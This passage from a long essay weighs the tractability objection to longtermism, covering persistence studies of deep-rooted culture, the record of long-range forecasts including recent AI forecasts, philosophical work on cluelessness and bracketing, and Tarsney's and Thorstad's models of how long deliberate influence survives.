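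Researchers usually judge an estimate by its t statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error (roughly, its typical margin of error). In ordinary data, chance alone should produce a t statistic above about 2 or below −2 only 5 per cent of the time. Persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5. Kelly generated pairs of unrelated random maps and sampled each pair at 200 points. When the correlation between points faded out over about a third of the map's width, nearly half the comparisons gave a t statistic above 2. The threshold that chance would cross only 5 per cent of the time was about 5.5.

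In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns with strong correlations between neighbours. The variance of the average was about 20.5 times what it would have been if the towns had been independent, so the 250 towns gave only as precise an estimate of the average as about 12 independent towns would have.

Kelly has applied this objection to the published literature several times. In 2019 he examined 27 studies from leading journals and judged about a quarter of the results to be robust. In *Understanding Persistence*, he applied simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, which typically cut the estimated effects by more than half. Kelly (2021) compared 20 studies with artificial noise and found that few did much better.

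The 2019 test had an obvious weakness, which was that it used each study's simplest regression, without the original researchers' controls. Conley and Kelly tested 30 studies with their full controls, and the results were worse. Only 2 remained significant at the 5 per cent level, and 2 more at the 10 per cent level. When they analysed large regions of the map separately, two-thirds of the studies had at least one region where the effect was in the opposite direction to the overall result.

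Conley and Kelly say that the effects of the past could be very large or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Their main method usually divides the data into only four large groups of places, so it will often miss a real effect of moderate size.

Defenders of the original studies can point to the comparisons of women in the same district and of immigrants' children in the same country, which are harder to explain by geography, although these people's ancestors also came from neighbouring places that resembled one another. Researchers can also disagree about how to test a result. Kelly pointed out that a later study by Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, which linked slave raids to distrust today, is no longer statistically significant without the respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. But those three countries supply about a quarter of the sample, which is a lot to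 discard as outliers.

The plough study seems the strongest of the three because it draws on several kinds of comparison. Even so, Kelly's work makes it unwise to rely on the exact size of any of these effects.

### Whether people can pass on values deliberately

The Forethought Foundation, which funds research on the long-run future, hired a researcher to review seven persistence papers, including the three described above. He expected them to be wrong and found problems in many, but he came away believing that values persist across generations to a small degree. He estimated that a change of one standard deviation in the cause typically changes the outcome by about 0.1 standard deviations. From this he guessed that at most 10 per cent of a deliberate cultural change would survive.

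The figures don't justify that guess. The cause and the outcome are usually different things, such as a farming tool and an opinion about women, so the figure of 0.1 doesn't measure how much of an original change remains. The size of the figure also depends on whether researchers compare individuals or countries. Between countries, the plough study's effect on women's employment is larger, at 0.38 standard deviations, partly because country averages remove most of the variation between individuals.

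His other conclusions are more useful for the tractability objection. None of the seven papers studied an effect that anyone had set out to produce. Some of the causes were also larger than anything a reformer could bring about or would want to. By one estimate, the slave trades left Africa in 1850 with half the population it would otherwise have had. The papers also don't show whether effects shrink with time, which would require measuring the same effect at several dates. Most of them compare only two.

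A reader of the review objected that the method could miss the most successful changes. Early Christians had a huge influence on Spain, but they also influenced Britain and Sweden, so comparing these countries would reveal little of that influence. Suppose two regions have equal populations, and 20 per cent of people in each support some norm. Reformers raise support in one region to 60 per cent, and the populations then mix until support is 40 per cent in both. A persistence study would find no difference between the regions, even though the total number of supporters has not fallen since the reform.

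The reviewer accepted the point but thought reformers still faced a difficult problem. Someone who changes one group's values can't count on the group to keep the new ones, because contact with outsiders will dilute them. The reformers need a norm that spreads to outsiders, or a way to reach a very large population. World religions have managed this, but so few movements have become world religions that a planner could hardly count on founding one.

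Even religions may pass on less than the survival of their names suggests. In *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids*, the economist Bryan Caplan reports that twin studies find parents strongly affect which religion their children say they belong to but have little effect on how religious the children become.

### Lasting effects that nobody foresaw

If the plough study is right, farmers who used ploughs thousands of years ago helped determine how many women own companies today, though they were trying to prepare their fields in time for planting. An observant farmer might have noticed that men did most of the ploughing and guessed that women would spend less time in the fields. But nobody could have foreseen offices and parliaments, or that beliefs that arose from ploughing would affect who worked in them.

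The plough is therefore evidence that effects can last, but also that nobody could have told which change was good. A longtermist needs influence that is both lasting and foreseeable, and evidence that effects last is not evidence that anyone can foresee them. In the running example, raising D from 100 years to 3,000 leaves the expected benefit at zero when q is 0.5, and raises the expected harm from 20,000 units to 600,000 when q is 0.4.

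The same histories include people who saw the harm but could not prevent it. In 1526, King Afonso of Kongo wrote to Portugal that slave traders were ruining his country and kidnapping even his relatives. He asked for the removal of all Portuguese merchants, as Nunn recounts, but the raids continued and the kingdom later collapsed. During the Black Death, the city council of Strasbourg wanted to protect the city's Jews, but a mob led by the butchers' and tanners' guilds deposed it. Afonso and the councillors were right about which outcome was better, although they were thinking of people alive at the time, not of effects in the twentieth century.

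### Forecasts over ten years or more

The plough might be a misleading example if people now forecast much better than early farmers could. *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, found too little good data to say how accurate forecasts are when they look at least ten years ahead. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and few forecasters stated how confident they were. Researchers also rarely compared forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that a trend will continue, so even a good record may not reflect skill.

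Some of the better evidence concerns technology. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had experts grade the list. They judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Progress in computing followed fairly steady trends, which probably made it easier to predict. But the list mostly covered which machines would exist, and a planner also needs to know how they will change people's lives.

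The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected some of the longest records of political forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), which he co-wrote, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat well-informed generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the time horizon lengthened.

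Scores on such questions need careful reading, because nuclear weapons spread slowly and borders rarely move. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose that 3 countries in 100 change their borders. A forecaster who gives every country a 3 per cent chance scores:

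0.97 × 0.03² + 0.03 × 0.97² ≈ 0.029

The forecaster can get that excellent-looking score without knowing which three countries will change, so we learn more from comparing specialists with generalists than from the scores alone.

The specialists' advantage also depended on a few events. Tetlock and his co-authors rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, and found that the advantage would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The results still suggest that knowledge of some subjects can help with forecasts 25 years ahead, which is modestly good news for longtermists. They are not evidence about forecasts over centuries, which nobody has been able to score.

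Planners also need a different kind of forecast from the ones in these studies. They have to know how the future would differ if they acted, and they will observe only one of the two futures. In principle, researchers could compare many similar cases with and without the action. But to detect a shift the size of m in the running example (a tenth of a percentage point in an outcome with even odds) with the usual level of reliability, they would need about 4 million cases of each kind, and there was only one industrial revolution. Planners therefore have to base their view of which direction is good on something other than a track record, such as a moral argument or an understanding of how the change works.

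### Recent forecasts about AI

Experts can go wrong over much shorter periods, and recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) about a range of risks and technologies. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

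A few surprising results can't show how reliable the specialists are, since a forecaster who gives many events an 8.6 per cent chance should expect some of them to happen. Repeated errors in one direction are harder to attribute to luck. These errors are also about speed, and someone can misjudge how soon a technology will arrive while being right about which uses would be harmful. Underestimating speed does the most damage to plans that need time, such as training researchers who will be ready in ten years or waiting for a harm to become visible before passing a law.

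## Philosophical arguments about actions whose long-run effects are unknown

Some philosophers think that planners who can't rely on a track record will also struggle to work out which direction is good by reasoning about the consequences, because the consequences of even a trivial action continue for as long as history does. If these philosophers are right, cluelessness affects everyone who cares about the results of their actions, not only people who try to steer a transformative development.

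### Lenman's argument

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a story from Max Tremmel, a priest in Passau, Germany. Tremmel's predecessor at the cathedral told him that, as a child, he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. The story is second-hand, but even if it is false, it illustrates how someone can do what any decent person would do, for excellent reasons, and cause a catastrophe decades later.

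In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used actions with unknown long-run effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on how good its consequences are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) outlines his argument. Actions that affect which people come to exist usually have enormous consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most serious actions affect this directly, and many trivial ones do so indirectly. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the total, and consequentialism seems to give no guidance.

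In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves explains how a trivial action could matter a great deal. Suppose you stop on your way home to help an old woman across the road. Both of you then arrive everywhere at slightly different times for the rest of the day, and you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, lives a different life and has different descendants.

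Greaves argues that these effects are unlikely to fade over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on your choice will probably grow with each generation. The good and bad effects can't be expected to cancel out either. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about √(2n/π) units away from zero. That is about 8 units after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000, so a one-unit benefit to the old woman soon becomes small by comparison. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one action will turn out better than another once all their effects are counted.

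Some philosophers accept much of this but deny that it refutes consequentialism. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, says it should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay that shares Lenman's title, argues that what fundamentally matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it. These replies may save consequentialism, but they don't help a planner choose. Adopting another moral theory wouldn't solve the planner's problem either because, as Greaves points out, any plausible theory gives consequences some weight.

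### Simple cluelessness

The distinction between what an action will cause and what one should expect it to cause helps the planner more. An action's expected value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might walking past her, and every such story about one choice has an equally plausible counterpart about the other. Greaves argues that one should give these matching stories equal probability. They then cancel exactly, and helping has the higher expected value because of its foreseeable benefit. She calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

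Lenman had objected to this kind of reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule of giving possibilities equal probability when you have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities, depending on how you divide the possibilities. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, red gets a probability of one half when the options are red and not red, but one tenth when you list ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some narrower version must be true. People rightly give heads a probability of one half when they know nothing about a coin, and doctors who interpret medical trials need some assumption about what to believe before they have the data. Nobody has worked out exactly where the narrower principle applies, but it seems safe to apply it to two matching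 stories about a future dictator.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between this harmless kind of cluelessness and the harmful kind fails, which leaves a worse problem than Greaves believes. The distinction does look unstable, because someone who thought long enough about helping strangers might find reasons to expect a systematic effect, such as kindness spreading. The case for good long-run effects would then no longer match the case for bad ones.

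### Complex cluelessness

The harmful kind of cluelessness, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are reasons to think one action will have much better long-run effects, different reasons to think the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators can estimate how many young children the nets save, but saving children also changes the size of the population, and the total effects on other people may be much larger than the benefit to the children.

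Researchers disagree about the direction of even the first of these effects. Parents may have fewer babies when they expect more of them to survive, and Mogensen cites some studies that find this offsets the lives saved and others that find it doesn't. A larger population might produce more inventions, or it might put more strain on the natural world. Foreign donors who pay for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it.

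These arguments don't cancel out by symmetry, because an argument on one side, such as an economist's evidence about invention, has no counterpart on the other that differs only in its conclusion. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires people to give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

The planner of 1750 had severe complex cluelessness about whether to speed up industry and which country to back. Nobody at the time knew enough to say that the arguments on each side "cancel out".

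Cases with the same structure are common in ordinary life, and Greaves mentions governments deciding whether to go to war and people deciding whether to have children or give up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without much distress, and we would worry about someone who couldn't decide whenever the arguments were inconclusive. She takes this as a sign that either altruists make too much of their unease or her description of the problem misses what causes it. One difference is that someone who gives up caffeine will find out within weeks whether it helped and can start again, whereas a planner whose results arrive after 250 years can't learn from them.

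### No settled probability

The running example shows why complex cluelessness differs from even odds. Suppose the planner knows that a push is equally likely to go the right way or the wrong way. Then q is 0.5 and the expected benefit is zero. If the plan also provides a certain benefit of 100 units by feeding some hungry people today, its expected value rises to 100, so it is better than doing nothing.

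Now suppose that any value of q from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable and the evidence favors none of them. The expected benefit then ranges from −20,000 to +20,000 units, and the plan is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Adding the certain 100 units shifts the range to between −19,900 and +20,100, and the plan is still neither better nor worse. If the two options had been equally good, even a tiny bonus would have made the plan better.

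Raising the stakes makes this worse. If S is a thousand times larger, the range becomes −20 million to +20 million. Longtermists usually reply that enormous importance makes up for weak influence, but this reply fails when the range for q includes values on both sides of 0.5, rather than a settled value above it.

Philosophers describe a person in this position as having imprecise probabilities, meaning that their beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions that each fit the evidence, rather than by a single function. This requires a rule for choosing, and Mogensen defends the plausibility of one called maximality. It permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set. In the running example, maximality permits either acting or doing nothing.

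Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish, a charity that arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500, so it looks better on direct effects alone. But either donation might also slightly change the risk of human extinction, and a change far too small to measure could outweigh everything else if the future is large enough. If Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value under even one reasonable probability function, the rule permits an impartial donor to give to it.

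Mogensen can't prove that the reasonable functions are so spread out, and says that his argument rests largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the malaria charity's supporters are right, but he has no theory of choice that supports their conclusion, takes the long run seriously and doesn't understate how uncertain we are.

A natural reply is that people should settle on precise probabilities, as orthodox Bayesian theory holds. Greaves allows that this may be correct. A planner who settles on 0.52 for q should then act, because the expected benefit is 4,000 units, while a planner with the same evidence who settles on 0.48 should refrain, because the expected loss is 4,000 units. Neither can give a reason for preferring their number to the other's, which makes the precision look arbitrary.

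Mogensen takes a better argument for precision from the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone offers you two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Suppose your probability for the event ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value of each bet then ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50, so maximality lets you decline each one. But taking both would guarantee you $5, and it seems irrational to decline both when you know you'll be offered both. Anyone with a precise probability would accept at least one.

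A more cautious rule is to judge each option by its lowest expected value. Under this rule, the planner should do nothing, because acting might have an expected value of −20,000 and the example counts doing nothing as zero. Mogensen thinks being rational can't require such pessimism. The example also makes inaction look better than it should by giving it a known value, when the money would otherwise go to something else whose effects are also unknown.

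Greaves doubts that being permitted to choose either option explains what is troubling here, because a donkey between two identical bales of hay may also choose either and has nothing to worry about. She finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate which options are permissible, so people have to act on a question that has no settled answer. That may describe the discomfort well, but it doesn't tell the planner what to do.

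### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Planners may also fail to think of the outcomes that matter most. This is called unawareness, and a wider range for q doesn't obviously capture it, because people can't judge the likelihood of something that has never occurred to them. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the example of would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. People today have presumably overlooked things too.

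Greaves and MacAskill reply that possibilities no one has thought of require no new theory of choice. A planner can add a "catchall" possibility that stands for all of them. Discovering more of them would change the estimates, but so would any new information, and people can still act reasonably on what they know. Even if the best option hasn't occurred to anyone, the known options may be good enough to justify acting.

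It is hard to estimate q within the catchall. Suppose the planner thinks q is 0.6 in the situations already considered and gives the catchall a probability of 30 per cent. If a push is equally likely to go either way in the catchall, then q overall is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.57, and the expected benefit is 14,000 units. But if the planner has no idea how the push would go there, q within the catchall could be anything from 0 to 1. Then q overall lies between 0.42 and 0.72, and the expected benefit between −16,000 and +44,000 units. To keep the whole range of q overall above 0.5, the planner would need to give the catchall a probability below one-sixth.

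So the dispute depends on whether unimagined possibilities involve simple or complex cluelessness. The medieval example gives some reason to think the cluelessness is complex. Much of what people have learned since the Middle Ages counts against spreading a religion by force, so the considerations that medieval planners missed were not equally likely to help or hurt their plan. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, also treat unawareness as a reason for imprecise probabilities, because precise ones look especially arbitrary when people know they are overlooking relevant possibilities.

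### Setting aside effects that one cannot assess

Many people would respond by ignoring the effects they can't assess and acting on the rest. Kollin and colleagues call this bracketing and try to turn it into an exact rule. In their version of the charity example, a malaria donation is worth 10 units to one child, and granting a wish is worth 1 unit to another. Future generations gain 50 units if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The probability that resources run out is 30 per cent after the wish, but anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent after the malaria donation. The total expected value of the wish is therefore 6, while that of the malaria donation is between −60 and 15, so neither is clearly better. If we ignore the effects on future generations, the malaria donation is better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for the wish.

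The simplest rule, bottom-up bracketing, considers each person separately, drops everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the rest. Kollin and colleagues show that it can go badly wrong. Suppose that an event, such as a drought, may or may not happen, and that its probability could be anything from 0 to 1:

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
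| Option A, drought | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, no drought | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, drought | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, no drought | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Nobody can tell which option is better for the second person or the third. The rule leaves both out of the comparison and selects A because of the first person's single unit, even though B has a higher total whatever happens.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined comparison is clear. In the drought example, the largest group is all three people, so B is better. In the charity example, it is the two children, so the malaria donation is better. Top-down bracketing can still rank three options in a circle, with each one better than the next. Someone who followed such a ranking naively might make a series of trades and end up worse off than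 they started. Kollin and colleagues propose a version for sequences of choices that they say avoids this.

The result can also depend on how we divide up the beneficiaries. If we treat the child at risk of malaria and future generations as a single group, it is unclear which option is better for that group, so the rule excludes both. Only the child who wants a wish remains, so the rule favors Make-A-Wish. Kollin and colleagues suggest very fine divisions, such as short episodes in a person's life or small regions of space and time, which would rule out this grouping. They still need to show that every sufficiently fine division gives the same answer.

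Di Giovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, extends the idea to people who are unsure which view about right choice is correct. Such people might give some weight to a view on which no two options are comparable, and without this extension, that view could prevent them from comparing any options.

Under bracketing, the planner of 1750 should probably feed people who are hungry in 1750. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing generally favours near-term causes. But it drops future people only when the comparison for them is unclear. If every reasonable value of q were above 0.5, future people would stay in the calculation and might dominate it. A danger to future people can also threaten people alive now. A reader commenting on the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* pointed out that many longtermists think AI may soon kill the same people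 who receive bednets, so a donor can't set AI risk aside as a problem for distant generations.

### Why cluelessness does not by itself favour the near term

Without bracketing or a similar principle, cluelessness gives no reason to prefer near-term charity, because bednets have unknown effects on the distant future just as pandemic research does. Mogensen doubts that maximality requires an impartial person to support projects aimed at the far future, because the evidence that they work is so poor, but he doesn't think it requires anyone to support bednets either. Someone who rejects longtermism because long-run effects are unknowable, but donates to a malaria charity because it does the most good overall, is overlooking the charity's own unknown long-run effects.

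Many people are ambiguity averse, which means they prefer known odds to unknown ones. They might consider the malaria charity the safer choice because good studies support its immediate benefits. Greaves and MacAskill think ambiguity aversion is irrational, and also that it may not favour bednets, because an option with a more uncertain payoff can make the overall result less uncertain. Suppose you will receive $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn containing red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You may add a bet that pays $100 on black, either on the same draw or on a draw from a second urn that is half red and half black. The second urn offers known odds, but betting on the first guarantees you $100 overall.

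An altruist should presumably care more about how the world turns out than about the certainty of their own contribution. The risk of human extinction is already very uncertain, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics would make it more uncertain. A donor who wants proof of having helped someone has a good, though not impartial, reason to choose bednets.

### How the tractability objection differs

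The tractability objection is much narrower than general cluelessness. People who raise it can agree that extinction would be terrible, or that an industrial revolution with less slavery and war would have been better. They doubt only that anyone knows how to bring about better outcomes. General cluelessness would undermine almost every attempt to make the world better overall, but a critic of plans to steer industry can consistently support a malaria charity, as long as their reason isn't a claim about the charity's total effects.

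The narrower objection is also easier to answer, because one good intervention would be enough. The planner wouldn't need a precise probability. If reasonable estimates of q ranged from 0.51 to 0.7, the expected benefit would lie between 2,000 and 40,000 units, and acting would be better than doing nothing on all of them. Greaves and MacAskill say that the objection is therefore very hard to sustain. It would defeat their argument only if every option open to society had a negligible effect on the expected value of the far future, and it were almost certain that neither research nor waiting would reveal a better one.

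Greaves and MacAskill's most measurable example is the Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in 1996 to look for asteroids that might hit Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and tracked over 90 per cent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $100 reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, their most cautious estimate, that is equivalent to saving 0.05 lives, twice the 0.025 lives that $100 of bednets saves in the near term. On the same population estimate, spending $100 to find the remaining large asteroids would save only 0.00003 lives, so the case for further work depends on expecting many more future people.

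Spaceguard shows that people can sometimes know which direction is good, since looking for asteroids is unlikely to make a collision more probable. But it doesn't support the inference that Garfinkel rejected, because an asteroid isn't a transformative development, and people can spot one in time without deciding how a new kind of society should work.

Greaves and MacAskill use AI as an example of such a development. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by at least 0.001 percentage points. With 10¹⁴ future people, that would save an expected 100 lives per $100. They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports the estimate. They also consider much lower estimates, which would reduce the benefit to 0.001 lives per $100, but call those estimates unreasonable.

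Those lower figures shrink the estimated benefit but still assume that the work does more good than harm, which a critic worried about cluelessness doubts. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be overly pessimistic to think that work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They list the treatment of cluelessness among the weakest points in their case, and their answer, though plausible, is a judgement. The estimate depends heavily on it. If the work had a 49% chance of doing good and a 51% chance of doing equal harm, their 100 lives saved per $100 would become an expected loss of two lives.

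## Formal models of how much influence survives

The claim that deliberate change doesn't last becomes easier to examine once someone puts a number on it. Suppose that each year there is a chance r that later events cancel an effect, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it survives for t years is then about e^(−rt), and its average duration is:

D = 1/r

In the running example, with q at 0.6, the effect lasts the original 100 years and totals 20,000 units if r is 1 per cent. If r is 0.01 per cent, it lasts 10,000 years and totals 2,000,000 units.

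A planner's effect ends when people reverse it or when they would have reached the same result anyway. Suppose a factory law has a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year, and that without the campaign for it, Parliament would have had a 4 per cent chance each year of passing it. Then r is about 5 per cent, and the campaign makes a difference for about 20 years. Making the law impossible to repeal would extend that only to 25 years, so protecting a change from its opponents achieves little if other people would soon have made the same change.

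Population growth can make up for some of the decay in a reform's influence. The world had about eight times as many people in 2000 as in 1750, an average growth rate of roughly 0.8 per cent a year. If r, the annual chance of a reform ending, was lower than that, a reform of 1750 that helped everyone alive would have had a larger expected benefit in 2000 than in its first year. If r was 1 per cent, the reform had only about an 8 per cent chance of surviving to 2000, and the larger population would not have made up for that.

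Uncertainty about r favours the longtermist. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The expected duration is then the average of 100 and 10,000 years, or 5,050 years, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that r is low. Averaging the two rates first would give about 0.5 per cent, and so a duration of only about 200 years.

### Tarsney's comparison

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses this kind of decay to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The first is on public health programmes in poor countries. Extrapolating from GiveWell's estimates, he assumes that this produces 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is on research into pandemics caused by new pathogens, intended to make human extinction less likely. He counts only the research's benefits more than 1,000 years from now, and mostly chooses figures unfavourable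 to the longtermist's case.

Tarsney estimates how much the research helps by supposing that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, out of some 10¹⁶ that people will do in that time. If every hour helps equally, the grant raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two in a hundred trillion. This number corresponds to m(2q − 1) in the running example. Tarsney assumes it is positive, so his model doesn't test whether the planner knows which direction is good.

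The benefit lasts until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the grant helped to save, or the arrival of a replacement, such as another intelligent species that would have evolved on Earth if humans had died out. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years.

In his steady-state model, people never leave the solar system. They produce 6 billion years of healthy life a year, about as much as today, for up to 500 million years. The grant's expected benefit is therefore 0.00012 healthy years annually, which takes about 83 million years to add up to the 10,000 healthy years that the health programmes provide. The research has the greater expected benefit only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, because the annual chance that another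 intelligent species evolves on Earth could plausibly exceed that threshold.

In his growth model, people start to settle other star systems 1,000 years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and so, roughly, does the number of stars. He assumes that the average star supports 300 million people. The value of the grant then depends mainly on:

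∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴

Cutting r to a tenth therefore multiplies the value by about 10,000 over part of the range. The research is worth more than the health programmes if r is below about 0.000135 a year, which is one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

| Chance of a nullifying event per year | People stay in the solar system | People settle other stars |
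|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

Tarsney is reasonably confident that r is below 1 per cent a year, but he can't rule out values so small that they hardly matter over the lifetime of the stars. Most of the published estimates he cites imply that today's extinction risk is at least 1 in 10,000 a year, which is close to the threshold in the growth model. On his cautious figures, the research is the better option only if people spread to other stars and their civilisation is at least about as safe as ours is on the more optimistic estimates.

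Those figures may be far too conservative. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much value as Earth does now, the research would be the better option in the steady-state model whenever r was below about 0.6 per cent a year.

Preventing extinction is also unusually durable. Tarsney expects r to be higher for attempts to reform institutions or change values, like that of the planner of 1750, because later people can undo such changes or make them without help. Even with a low r, a civilisation's survival might have little expected value if it kept moving between good and bad political systems. Tarsney thinks this deserves investigation, though he doubts that the good and bad periods would balance almost exactly.

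Tarsney also asks whether ignorance or lack of power is the bigger obstacle. He argues that someone who knew the chances of every consequence of every possible action could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. This partly answers the earlier worry that a planner of 1750 with a history book would still have had little influence. Leaders would have listened to a planner who predicted the date of the Lisbon earthquake of 1755. Unlike Tarsney's imaginary author, though, the planner would not have known what would have happened if people had acted differently.

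### Relying on tiny probabilities

Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to settle on single values for r and the other unknowns. He instead proposes minimum probabilities that he thinks a reasonable person should accept. These include a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 that people will settle other stars and, if they do, a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 that r will be one in a million or lower. At these minimums, the probability of both is only one in a million, but that is enough to make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes, because one-millionth of 47 million is 47.

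Adding a one-in-a-million chance that future people will use whole stars to power computers running happy simulated minds makes the research worth at least 160 billion times as much. An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested that some of the more extravagant assumptions might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls this overconfident, but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

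He is uneasy about winning the argument this way. The chance that the grant makes the difference between survival and extinction is two in a hundred trillion, and most of the expected value also depends on the one-in-a-million scenario. Together, these give a chance of about 1 in 50 quintillion. Philosophers call such choices Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They use "fanaticism" for the willingness to give up a large, certain benefit for a minuscule chance of an astronomical one. Longtermists who reply that larger stakes can always make up for weaker influence have to accept fanaticism.

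One response is to accept the gamble, because rules for ignoring small probabilities can have strange results. The size of a probability depends on how people divide up their efforts. Suppose everyone ignores chances below one in a billion. A donor with $1 million should then ignore extinction research, because the donation would reduce the risk by only about 2 in 100 trillion. A government that spent $1 trillion would reduce the risk by about 2 in 100 million, so it should take the research seriously, even though each million dollars buys the same reduction in both cases.

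The other response is to look for a principled limit on such gambles, and Tarsney has proposed one based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Under Tarsney's rule, people must never choose a dominated option, but they may otherwise depart from expected value and ignore small probabilities. The more uncertain they already are about how well the world will go, the fewer such departures the rule allows. Tarsney concludes that the rule probably still requires people to favour extinction research when that has the higher expected value, but he considers the case borderline.

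In *How to neglect the long term*, Hayden Wilkinson points out that people who reject longtermism purely because of a rule about choice would have to reject it even if there were more future people or better opportunities to help them. Most people who raise the tractability objection would not want to go that far, because their complaint is about the opportunities.

The disagreement is smaller for someone who thinks the probabilities are larger. If $1 million reduced the risk of extinction by one in ten million, and settlement of other stars were more likely than not, the case would depend on less improbable events. So the dispute may be partly about how much good a grant does, and not only about the theory of choice.

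### Thorstad's three limits

David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, asks how often a decision's long-run effects should outweigh everything else. He accepts that they may have in the 1990s, when the US Congress decided whether to fund the Spaceguard asteroid survey. An asteroid more than a kilometre across hits Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. Thorstad assumes that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that 10¹³ people will live in the future if humanity survives. The survey cost about $70 million, which he estimates is roughly $7 for each expected future life.

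That figure seems to leave out how rarely large asteroids hit Earth. Multiplying all his inputs gives about 1,700 lives saved by a survey that protects people for a century, or around $42,000 per life. The best health charities save a life for several thousand dollars. But this calculation uses 10¹³ future people, the lowest estimate Thorstad considers, and with 10¹⁵ the cost would fall to about $420 per life. The survey can therefore still save lives for less than those charities do, though this depends much more on the number of future people than it would if the $7 figure were right.

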